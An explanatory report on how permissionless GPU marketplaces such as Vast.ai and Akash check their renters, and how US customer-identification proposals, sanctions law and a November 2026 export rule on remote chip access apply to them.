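# Permissionless GPU marketplaces, customer checks and export controls on computing power

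## How GPU marketplaces work and what customer checks are for

A GPU marketplace is an online service that matches people who want to rent graphics processors (GPUs) with independent owners, from firms with spare servers to individuals with one gaming PC. GPUs were first made to draw images on screens, and they now do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Recent ones are expensive, so many users rent them by the hour, usually from a cloud company. Some marketplaces require only an email address and a means of payment from new customers, and others require only a cryptocurrency wallet.

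Suppose an AI company headquartered in China wants to rent many recent Nvidia GPUs. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has required suppliers to get a license before shipping advanced chips to a data center that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to such a company (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Within days, according to a CNBC report relayed by Stan in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026), chip sellers told neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in GPUs, to expect no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. A neocloud that depends on those sellers has good reason to turn the company away. The effect of that refusal depends on whether marketplaces would accept the same customer and have enough GPUs to be useful to it.

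### Who sells GPU time

Renters pay for GPU time, which sellers usually count in GPU-hours. Eight GPUs used for a day make 192 GPU-hours. The renter is whoever pays, whether a person, a company or a software agent. The host is the person or company whose machine does the work. There may also be an operator, a company or foundation that runs the website, matches renters with hosts or handles the payments.

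In a mainstream cloud such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), host and operator are the same company. AWS owns or leases its data centers and contracts with each customer directly. Much of what it sells is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), raw computing capacity on which customers run software they choose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and the privacy policies of AWS, Google, Microsoft and three smaller GPU clouds to identify what these companies know about their customers. Typical records include legal names, phone numbers, government-issued identity documents, bank or card details, tax identifiers and the places from which customers log in. The list covers the group as a whole, and a small customer of any one provider may never have to show a passport.

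Vast.ai runs a marketplace for renting GPUs that other people own. Its hosts range from individuals with a single PC to certified data centers. They install the company's management software, list their GPUs and set their own prices. Vast.ai provides the search page, accounts and billing, but the rental contract is between the renter and the host.

Akash Network replaces most of the operator's work with a protocol, a set of rules that software enforces. It uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can secretly change it. A program on the blockchain records each renter's order and each host's offer, holds the renter's money during the rental and pays the host from it. No employee has to approve the deal. Renters can also manage their rentals and pay by credit card through a conventional website called Console, and in that case a company may act as an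 intermediary.

### Permissionless for whom

"Permissionless" means open to anyone without an operator's approval. A marketplace can let anyone host GPUs but check its renters, or check its hosts but let anyone rent. Whether its payment system is permissionless is a separate question.

Anyone with suitable hardware can register as a host on Akash, which calls its hosts providers. Some providers have passed a security audit, and renters can limit offers to audited ones. But according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, anyone on the network can assign the "audited attributes" that renters filter by, so how far renters can trust the label depends on the reputation of whoever assigned it. Vast.ai also lets anyone who accepts its hosting agreement and sets up a working machine become a host, and renters can filter for data centers whose certifications Vast.ai has verified.

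These badges protect renters from bad hosts, but a marketplace full of verified hosts may know almost nothing about its customers. Renters can also know little about their hosts. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an independent review of GPU clouds, criticized Vast.ai because renters generally see a machine's country and an ID number for the data center, but not which company runs it.

Vast.ai rents to anyone who verifies an email address and pays in advance. Akash requires only a funded wallet (software that holds the keys to a blockchain account). The payment method can make the checks on either service stricter or looser. If a renter pays by credit card, a bank has already identified the cardholder. Cryptocurrency may pass through a payment company that does its own checks, or go directly from the renter's wallet to the program on the blockchain, with no company in between.

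Marketing tends to blur these meanings. Aethir is a network that pays for GPU time with its own token and says it has about 440,000 GPU containers in 94 countries. In *Decentralized GPU Compute* (February 2026), the company told customers that this spread let it "circumvent GPU export controls" while complying with local regulations. That claim is about where the chips are, but the US rule that followed nine months later applies wherever they are. It depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so spreading machines across many countries does not avoid it. The advertisement is not evidence that Aethir has served a restricted customer, but it shows that at least one network saw the controls as a selling point.

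### A rental on a company-run marketplace

To rent on Vast.ai, a user first creates an account by giving an email address and clicking a link to confirm it. Vast.ai also learns the user's internet protocol (IP) address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and can use it to infer their internet provider and approximate location. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may also collect a name, postal address and telephone number. Users don't have to provide these, but they may lose access to some features if they refuse. No host is involved at this stage, so the host has none of this information.

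According to Vast.ai's *Billing* page, renters must buy credit before renting, either by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com. The minimum deposit is $5. A card payment gives Stripe the card details and can be traced to the cardholder's bank. A cryptocurrency payment gives the processor a record of the transaction and any other information it requires from users. In both cases, the marketplace operator sees how much credit was added to the account.

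The renter then searches the listed machines by GPU model, price, location and reliability score, and rents one. The host has set its terms beforehand and does not review the renter. The operator knows which account is using which machine and for how long.

On the host's machine, the marketplace's software starts a container, a sealed-off package holding a program and everything it needs to run. The renter connects remotely and uses it like their own computer. The host owns the hardware and can observe how hard the GPUs are working and how much data moves in and out. Whether it can see more depends on its honesty and skill. Vast.ai's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* says that hosts have "limited incentive" to look at customers' data because trusted status takes time to earn, and that data-center hosts sign expanded agreements. Such incentives protect data less than a technical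 barrier would, and Vast.ai itself advises customers with sensitive work to encrypt their data and keep passwords off rented machines.

Vast.ai charges the renter by the second and stops the rental when the credit runs out. It later pays the host, with the first payout delayed by about two weeks. Because the payment comes from Vast.ai, the host can complete a rental without learning the renter's name.

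Information about a marketplace customer is split among the operator, the payment company and the host. The operator has an email address, an IP address, a record of use and perhaps a name. The payment company has the card or cryptocurrency transaction, and the host sees the machine at work. A mainstream cloud provider holds most of this information itself, so it can notice inconsistencies much more easily. A marketplace operator can make up some of the difference if it wants to. Vast.ai's policy, for example, allows the company to examine personal information to detect one user with several accounts.

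### A rental on a protocol

On Akash, the renter starts with a wallet instead of an account. The wallet must hold ACT, a credit pegged to the US dollar, which the renter can get by destroying some of Akash's own token, AKT, or by paying with a card in Console. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the renter then submits a deposit of at least about 5 ACT and a description of what the job needs, such as the number of GPUs and the highest acceptable price. A program on the blockchain holds the deposit in escrow and releases money only under set conditions.

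The description becomes an order, which stays open for about five minutes. Hosts run software that watches the blockchain for new orders. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* describes a "bid engine" that compares each order with the host's features and free capacity, calculates a price and submits a bid. Most bids arrive within two minutes. These criteria don't include who placed the order, and nobody at the host has to review the order.

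When the renter accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine. Every step so far has taken place on a ledger that anyone can read, which shows the renter's account address, the resources ordered, the chosen host and the price. These records are more open than those of a mainstream cloud, which keeps its customer records private, but they identify the renter only by an address, a string of characters that anyone can create.

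The renter then sends the host a manifest, a detailed file with instructions for starting the containers. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* lists its contents: full specifications of each service, its settings, its network ports and any credentials needed to fetch software from a private store. The file goes directly to the host over an encrypted connection, and the blockchain keeps no copy. The host therefore learns which software it is about to run and can see the network address the file came from. That address may be the only clue to the renter's location that anyone in the rental receives, and a small host has little reason to keep it.

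The containers usually start within a minute. The program then pays the host with each new block of transactions, which the blockchain adds about every six seconds. At 0.01 ACT per block, an hour (600 blocks) costs 6 ACT, so the minimum deposit lasts fifty minutes. When the renter ends the lease, the program returns the rest of the deposit.

A renter who already holds the tokens can do all this without going through a payment company. One who pays by card in Console leaves card details with a processor. A renter who buys tokens on an exchange that checks its customers also leaves a name there, and investigators with legal powers can try to connect that name to the address, but they would be doing so after the computing is finished.

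Clore.ai, another marketplace with both hosts and renters, has an arrangement closer to Vast.ai's. According to its *Privacy Policy*, it collects an email address at registration and uses it to authenticate the account and contact its owner.

### What a customer check is meant to establish

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to find out who their customers are. In computing, KYC means that a provider establishes and verifies a customer's identity and, for a company, its ownership, before or during the service. Heim and colleagues give two reasons for such checks. They let a provider refuse customers whom the law excludes, and they leave records that can link a computing job to a real person after something has gone wrong. An email address does little for the first purpose, but it can help with the second if the email provider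 knows more about the customer than the marketplace does.

Verifying a customer's identity may not show whether export controls apply to it. A company in Singapore could have genuine Singaporean registration papers and a parent in Beijing. It would pass an identity check but still fall under the US rule, which covers any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran). To catch this, the seller has to trace the company's ownership up to its ultimate parent. Banks do the same for risky clients when they look for the "beneficial owner", whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. Heim and colleagues note that this can mean commissioning intelligence reports, and they think such measures may be necessary against a well-funded customer who is trying to hide. A marketplace seems unlikely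 to do this for someone who has deposited $5.

The quantity of computing matters too, because some duties begin only above a certain size. The US rule applies when a data center, or a group of linked data centers, provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to the companies it covers. TPP is the rule's measure of chip speed, and regulators can add it up across chips. Sellers bill by the number of GPUs and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues judge those records "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to falsify, whereas a customer can fake many names, addresses and device details. Multiplying the rented computing speed by the time gives the most the customer can have computed. But each seller sees only its own sales, and a customer may have accounts with several, so Heim and colleagues want providers to standardize and combine their reports.

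A customer's purpose is harder to establish. Sellers can ask about it and compare the answer with how the hardware is used, since training a large model keeps many GPUs busy at a steady rate and produces recognizable traffic between them. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy. They also warn that most such studies used jobs the researchers had run themselves, and that a 5 percent error rate may be far too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Their discussion concerns clouds with tens of thousands of chips in one place, whereas a host with eight GPUs sees only a small part of any large job, and only for a short time.

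The data that marketplaces do collect answer some of these questions better than others. A name checked against documents identifies the customer. A wallet address shows when the same account has paid for two rentals, and the US Treasury publishes some addresses that belong to sanctioned parties, the people and companies with whom US law forbids dealings. An unlisted address reveals neither its owner's name nor nationality. An IP address indicates where a connection enters the internet, which is only indirect evidence about the person using it. An American on a business trip to Shanghai has a Chinese IP address, and the Singapore subsidiary in the earlier example does not.

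Some sellers treat these as separate tasks. In December 2026 Bitdeer AI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, blocked connections from IP addresses in Country Group D:5 and separately strengthened its KYC reviews for all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026). The block takes little effort and works immediately. It would stop a careless customer in a listed country, but only the reviews could reveal that a customer elsewhere has a parent company in one.

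### Restricted users and unvetted users

Interest in these checks comes from two worries. One is about restricted parties: sanctioned people and companies, organizations on the Entity List (the US Commerce Department's list of parties to which exporting controlled items requires a license), and companies that the new rule covers because of their parent company's location. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release on the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The fear is that a rival state's companies will rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Building a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing, so this worry is mostly about large quantities, although a sanctions ban can also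 apply to a small rental.

The other worry concerns people whom nobody has checked, whatever their nationality. A criminal in Ohio who rents four GPUs to run a model with its safeguards removed may be on no list, and export rules based on where a customer is headquartered would not cover them. It matters more whether anyone would notice the misuse at the time or could identify the renter afterwards. Depending on the harm, a small amount of computing power may be enough to cause it. The scheme that Heim and colleagues propose would not reach this case, because it targets the few customers able to build the most advanced systems. They suggest waiving safety rules for smaller customers, partly to protect the privacy of ordinary users.

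A check that serves one purpose can miss the other. A Chinese AI developer that registers under its own name, provides its documents and pays by bank transfer has been thoroughly vetted but may still be restricted. A student in Toronto who rents one GPU with an email address and cryptocurrency breaks no rule by going unvetted. Screening names against a government list would catch the developer only if it is listed, and would not affect the student. Full identity checks on everyone would cover both, but the expense and loss of privacy would fall mainly on people like the student. The unvetted and restricted groups also overlap, because restricted parties trying to avoid detection have good reason to pose as anonymous hobbyists. An operator that collects only email addresses cannot reliably count how many of its customers are doing this.

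## What customer-identification and sanctions rules require of compute sellers

No general American law requires companies that rent out GPUs to verify their customers' identities. Since 2021, two presidents have told the Commerce Department to impose such a requirement on sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The department published a detailed draft rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version. Sanctions law already forbids American sellers to deal with certain people, whether or not the sellers check who their customers are, and leaves sellers to decide how to comply.

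### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

The customer-check proposal was a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain the records. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), or Executive Order 13984, gave this as its reason for requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreigners who open accounts. President Trump signed it on the last full day of his first term. Providers were to record each foreign customer's name, address, national identification number and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address. They were also to record the time and IP address of each login.

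The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules. The department instead asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21. Commenters reported that providers had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method, which is about what Vast.ai requires now.

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, added that American providers were to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and to tell the government when a foreigner used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce put both orders into one draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

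The draft covered any "US person" who offers IaaS, a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents, companies organized in the United States and anyone located there. It applied to American resellers and free trials, with no minimum size, but not to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure was the number of core IaaS providers. The higher figure also included every telecommunications reseller in the country, because Commerce could not tell how many of them resold computing.

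Each provider would have had to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. The provider would first have had to collect enough information from every applicant to determine whether the applicant and everyone who owned or controlled it were US persons. If they all were, no further checks would have applied, but the provider could not have relied on the applicant's word alone.

A foreign applicant would have had to supply:

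- a full legal name, or every name under which a company does business
- an address and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or wallet address
- an email address and telephone number
- for a company, the country whose law governs it and its beneficial owners

The provider would also log the IP addresses the customer used. Beneficial owners, defined as people who exercised "substantial control" over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it, would have to go through the same identification. Commerce dropped the national identification number that the 2021 order had called for because it judged verifying the numbers too burdensome and unnecessary.

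A provider was to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its written program also had to explain when it would refuse or close an account and what a customer could do while checks were under way. For example, a provider might allow limited use with extra monitoring, so a customer could have done some computing before the provider confirmed who they were.

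Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it. Every year they would certify their program to Commerce and report how many foreign customers they could not verify. Foreign resellers would need equivalent programs. A provider that knew a reseller was not complying and had not fixed the problem would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce could also restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or a whole country if it found a pattern of malicious use.

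Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" to identify, watch for and respond to warning signs of abuse, overseen by senior managers. The Secretary of Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat data with other companies. A provider that was good at spotting attacks could therefore, in principle, have avoided collecting names. That exemption makes sense for a rule about hacking, but spotting attacks would do little to find a restricted AI developer, whose training run may look like any other customer's.

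### Reports on large training runs

Providers exempt from identity checks would still have had to report AI training. A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could lead a foreign person to train a covered model, counted from the transaction or from when the provider learned of it. The report would have identified the customer and its ultimate owners, estimated the number of operations in the training run, and given the expected start and end dates and the main type of AI chip. It would also have described how the customer protected the finished model from theft and listed security incidents from the previous four years. Foreign resellers would have reported to their American provider, which would have passed the information on.

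Under the draft, "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, and a provider that deliberately avoided the facts could still be treated as knowing them. Commerce left the technical definition of a covered model to later notices. Until then, Biden's order set a provisional test of more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster in a single data center with very fast internal connections and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That speed is roughly the combined peak of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Machines scattered among independent hosts would not have met the test however many a customer rented, because the cluster had to be in one data center.

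### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. The 2021 order remains in force. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a White House notice from March, lists it among the measures taken under an emergency that the president extended for another year. Commerce is therefore still instructed to write identity-check rules. The 2021 order mentions "sub-lessees" and accounts opened for resale, so a new draft could probably still cover some resellers.

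The proposal appears to be dormant. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but that entry relies on a copy of the text from March 2025. The White House notice a year later does not mention the proposal, and neither does the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November 2026 rule on remote access, which is based on separate export-control powers.

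Business groups had opposed the draft. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that compliance would divert money and attention from finding attackers. It doubted that identity checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American infrastructure using valid accounts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a new approach that paid more attention to risk and privacy. Neither organization specifically represents crypto networks or small GPU clouds, the sellers with the least experience checking customers. The Commerce Department asked whether small resellers would struggle, and offered to let them adopt the customer-identification program of the provider whose services they resold.

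ITIF's example is a good argument against relying on identity checks to stop skilled hackers, who can use someone else's account. The argument is weaker for a company that wants thousands of GPUs for months, because the company has to keep paying and somebody may notice the bill.

### A scheme for the largest customers

Shortly before the Commerce draft, Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should require detailed checks only on customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. They measured use in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, which cloud companies can work out from their billing records.

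Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold for customer checks at about the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviewing it regularly as training methods improved. The cloud company would track each customer's total use and might issue warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected this to surprise few customers, since most would use either far less or far more than the threshold, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve a sales team.

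For customers above the threshold, the checks would be stricter than those Commerce later proposed. A corporate customer would provide proof of incorporation and lists of its directors and board members. Its key personnel and beneficial owners would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. The cloud company would check these details against official registries, ask what the computing was for, and watch for changes in use. If a customer was renting out the capacity, the cloud company might also have to look into that.

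The cloud company would also keep records of the customers it accepted and refused, and report those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggested included a place on a sanctions list or the Entity List, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for much more computing than current leading models need. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers because a cloud company can cut off a rental at any time, whereas the government cannot recall an exported chip. They preferred to let most customers rent under supervision and to require a license for large sales to companies on the Entity List.

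Almost everyone on a GPU marketplace would fall below Egan and Heim's threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A machine with eight GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second without interruption, would need about 80 years to do as many. Hobbyists, university labs, small companies adapting open-weight models and criminals renting a few machines would all go unchecked. Egan and Heim accepted this, writing that some less demanding models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but that monitoring all AI computing would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful.

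Egan and Heim were more worried about customers who split a large project into pieces, as people once broke up bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Each cloud company would have to detect one customer posing as several, and the companies would need to pool their records, though Egan and Heim noted that antitrust law might hinder this. Marketplaces make the problem harder because one customer can rent machines from dozens of hosts, but the marketplace operator can still add up the total if it knows which accounts belong to the same customer.

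They also saw the 2021 order as a possible base for a two-level system, with light checks on all IaaS customers and detailed ones on the largest. The United States has adopted neither.

### What sanctions law already demands

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American sanctions. US persons may not provide services to anyone on its list of blocked people and companies. They also generally may not provide services to customers in places under a near-total embargo, such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea, unless they have a license or an exemption applies. These rules have no minimum purchase size, so renting one GPU to a prohibited customer for an hour can be a violation.

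Civil liability for sanctions violations is strict, so a seller can owe a penalty even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, who the customer was. Most sanctions programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also relied on in its 2024 draft. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A deliberate violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

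OFAC does not require a particular form of customer check. Its enforcement guidelines treat a seller's compliance program, size and sophistication as reasons to raise or lower a penalty. An operator that collects only email addresses therefore breaks no rule by doing so, but it has little protection if a customer turns out to be sanctioned.

A 2021 settlement with BitPay, one of the companies that process Vast.ai's cryptocurrency deposits, shows how sanctions rules apply to a payment intermediary. OFAC found that BitPay had screened its direct customers, the merchants, but had not used the information it held about the merchants' buyers. Buyers with IP addresses in Iran, North Korea, Crimea and other sanctioned places had spent about $129,000 in 2,102 transactions, and BitPay paid $507,375 to settle. A GPU marketplace that logs IP addresses but never checks them against a list of embargoed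 places is in a similar position.

Under OFAC's "50 percent rule", a company is blocked if blocked people together own half or more of it, even if the company itself is on no list. For example, if three sanctioned businessmen each own 20 percent of a software firm, the firm is blocked because they own 60 percent combined. Commerce's 2024 draft would have required a provider to identify people who own at least 25 percent of a customer, and none of the three does. Unless one of them also had substantial control of the firm, a provider could have followed the draft exactly and still rented GPUs to a blocked company.

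The 50 percent rule depends on ownership by sanctioned people, so Chinese nationality or a Beijing headquarters alone does not trigger it. Many Chinese AI companies are not on any OFAC blocking list. Some are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that alone does not block a company's money or forbid all services to it. Sanctions law would therefore stop an American marketplace from renting to a blocked Russian bank, but might allow it to rent to a large Chinese AI developer.

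Some internet services are exempt from sanctions. Congress has barred presidents from using the emergency powers act to restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or most trade in existing "informational materials" such as books and films. For Iran, OFAC's General License D-2, issued in 2022, also permits many services that help people communicate online, including cloud services that support them. Renting out a GPU server to run a messaging app for Iranians might qualify, but renting it out to train a commercial AI model probably would not. A marketplace that does not know what its customers are running cannot tell whether the license applies.

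### Operators, hosts and protocols

Customer-identification and sanctions rules are both written for transactions with a seller, but on a GPU marketplace different parties share that role. Commerce's draft rule did not directly discuss marketplaces, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

Vast.ai's operator would probably have counted as a provider, because it is an American company that opens accounts and takes payment for computing. Even if renters contract with hosts for the computing, they contract with Vast.ai for their accounts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a customer as anyone who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. The operator's position under sanctions law is clearer, because it is a US person that provides a service to renters and handles their money. An operator based entirely abroad would have been outside the draft, and sanctions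 law would reach it mainly through its dealings with Americans.

The draft rule was a poor fit for marketplace hosts. Its definition covered "any United States person" offering IaaS, which would include a man in Ohio who rents out his gaming PC through a marketplace. Read literally, the rule would have required him to write an identification program and certify it to Commerce every year. He could not have used the provision that let resellers rely on another company's program, because he owns his machine and resells nothing. Commerce surely did not intend this, since its estimate of affected companies was too low to include thousands of individuals. To avoid this result, the rule would have needed either a minimum size or a provision making the marketplace operator responsible for its hosts.

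A host in Poland would have been neither an American provider nor, in most cases, a "foreign reseller", which the draft defined as someone who opens an IaaS account to resell the service. The operator's own duties could still have covered the renter. A seller's size does not affect whether it has violated sanctions law. The host in Ohio is liable if his machine is rented to a sanctioned customer, and on Vast.ai he has no way of learning the customer's name. OFAC would have little reason to pursue him when it could pursue the operator.

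Akash may have no operator to pursue. Commerce's draft applied to individuals and "entities", which included partnerships, associations and other organizations, and a program on a blockchain is none of these. The hosts could still have counted as providers. An American company that ran the Console website and bought computing for customers who paid by card might have been a provider or an American reseller. If a renter used a wallet to deal directly with the protocol, any checks would have fallen to the host.

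### How far sanctions reach software

Treasury tested whether it could sanction such software directly in the case of Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Users deposit coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. To withdraw, they prove cryptographically that they are entitled to the money, without revealing which deposit was theirs. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, hold the money and check the proofs. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the main contracts, so nobody could alter them or switch them off.

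OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying a North Korean hacking group had used it to launder more than $455 million. Six users sued, and a federal court in Texas sided with Treasury. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The case depended on whether the unchangeable contracts were "property" under the emergency powers act, which lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes being able to keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the contracts, and the North Korean hackers could still use them after the sanctions took effect. Treasury argued that the programs counted as contracts or services, which its regulations list as types of property. The court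 answered that an ordinary contract needs at least two parties, and that the software was a tool for performing a service, not a service itself. It acknowledged the danger of leaving such software beyond the reach of sanctions but said that Congress would have to fix the law.

Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. The following month the Texas court ruled that they had been unlawful and barred Treasury from enforcing them. In August 2025 a New York jury still convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash co-founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it could not agree on a charge of conspiring to violate sanctions.

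*Van Loon* would protect a GPU marketplace only in part. It binds courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it concerned software that no one could change. Akash's token holders can vote to change its software, so Treasury could argue that somebody controls it. Even a protocol that nobody could alter would need hosts who own the GPUs and can unplug them, whereas Tornado Cash needed no physical machine devoted to a particular customer. The ruling would not excuse an American host who rents a GPU to a blocked company, because the host is providing a service in the ordinary sense.

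### Rules outside the United States

Through 2025, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore had no general law requiring compute sellers to verify their customers' identities. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify traders who sell to consumers and to collect their identity documents and payment details. On a GPU marketplace, this rule would identify business hosts but not renters, and small marketplace operators are exempt. Singapore extended its Cybersecurity Act to major cloud and data center companies in 2024, but their duties under it concern security and incident reporting.

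Since 2022 the British Treasury has been able to fine companies for breaching financial sanctions without proving that they knew or suspected they were breaking the rules. In October 2025 the EU barred European companies from providing high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. A European marketplace that accepts anyone with an email address must comply with that ban but has no reliable way to recognize a Russian company.

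China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies that sell cloud services or server hosting to obtain customers' real identities and refuse those who will not provide them. The law serves domestic policing, and the records stay with Chinese companies and authorities, so it does not help American regulators find Chinese customers who rent GPUs abroad.

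## What the US export rule on remote access covers

US export controls apply to goods, software and technical know-how. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of its calculations, and for years the US government treated such rentals as a service outside its export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this for large rentals in November 2026. Its new rule depends on how much computing a data center supplies to certain companies, so it fits a conventional cloud much better than a marketplace with hundreds of independent hosts.

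### Why renting was not an export

A company unsure how the export rules apply to its business can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. In a January 2009 opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern most commercial exports from the United States. It reasoned that the seller ships nothing to the customer. Sending the customer a program to install could still be an export, because the program would cross the border.

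BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's guide to the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency reasoned similarly about software hosted on American servers. Remote use by foreigners did not count as an export as long as they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

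These opinions came years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023 BIS extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. After that, the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou needed a license to buy a thousand Nvidia H100 GPUs for its own data center, but not to rent the same number from a Singaporean company.

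In May 2025, BIS warned that a chip supplier might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The controls still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

### Steps in 2026

In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls on chip exports to China. It had presumed that it would refuse licenses for chips like Nvidia's H200, but now it would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as the H200 does. One condition was that the buyer have know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. BIS therefore required customer checks by data centers in China before it controlled rentals by data centers elsewhere.

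The new policy did not extend to Chinese companies' foreign operations. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), BIS still presumed that it would deny licenses for exports to companies outside China whose headquarters or parent company was in China. A Chinese company thus had a better chance of getting a license for H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore, where it could rent them instead.

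That same week, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data center contractor Introl, links the bill to reports that Chinese companies were renting thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in other countries. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill, and it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

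The bill's weak point is its definition of remote access, which covers using a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, from a different location. "Cloud" can mean a bare server, but the US government's standard definition of cloud computing also includes finished applications such as webmail. A Chinese company that sends questions to a chatbot is, in a sense, remotely using the GPUs that run it. The bill would give BIS the power to regulate remote access but would not itself ban any particular rental, so BIS could exclude such cases when it wrote the regulations, though companies would have to trust it to do so.

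The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, moved the license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, and some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. BIS also told legitimate data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. The guidance concerned sales of chips, so the Hangzhou company's subsidiary could keep renting.

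### What the November rule requires

BIS published the new controls as an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and the agency can revise the rule in response. The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "AI", because of an executive order on terminology. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as the H100, regardless of how capable the customer's models are.

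The new section, § 744.24, requires a license for exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers of chips when the party responsible knows that they are for a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing to covered companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The duty to get the license falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, and many marketplace operators never own or ship any. Some news coverage describes the rule more broadly than its wording supports. For example, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's research, describes it as treating remote access as an export.

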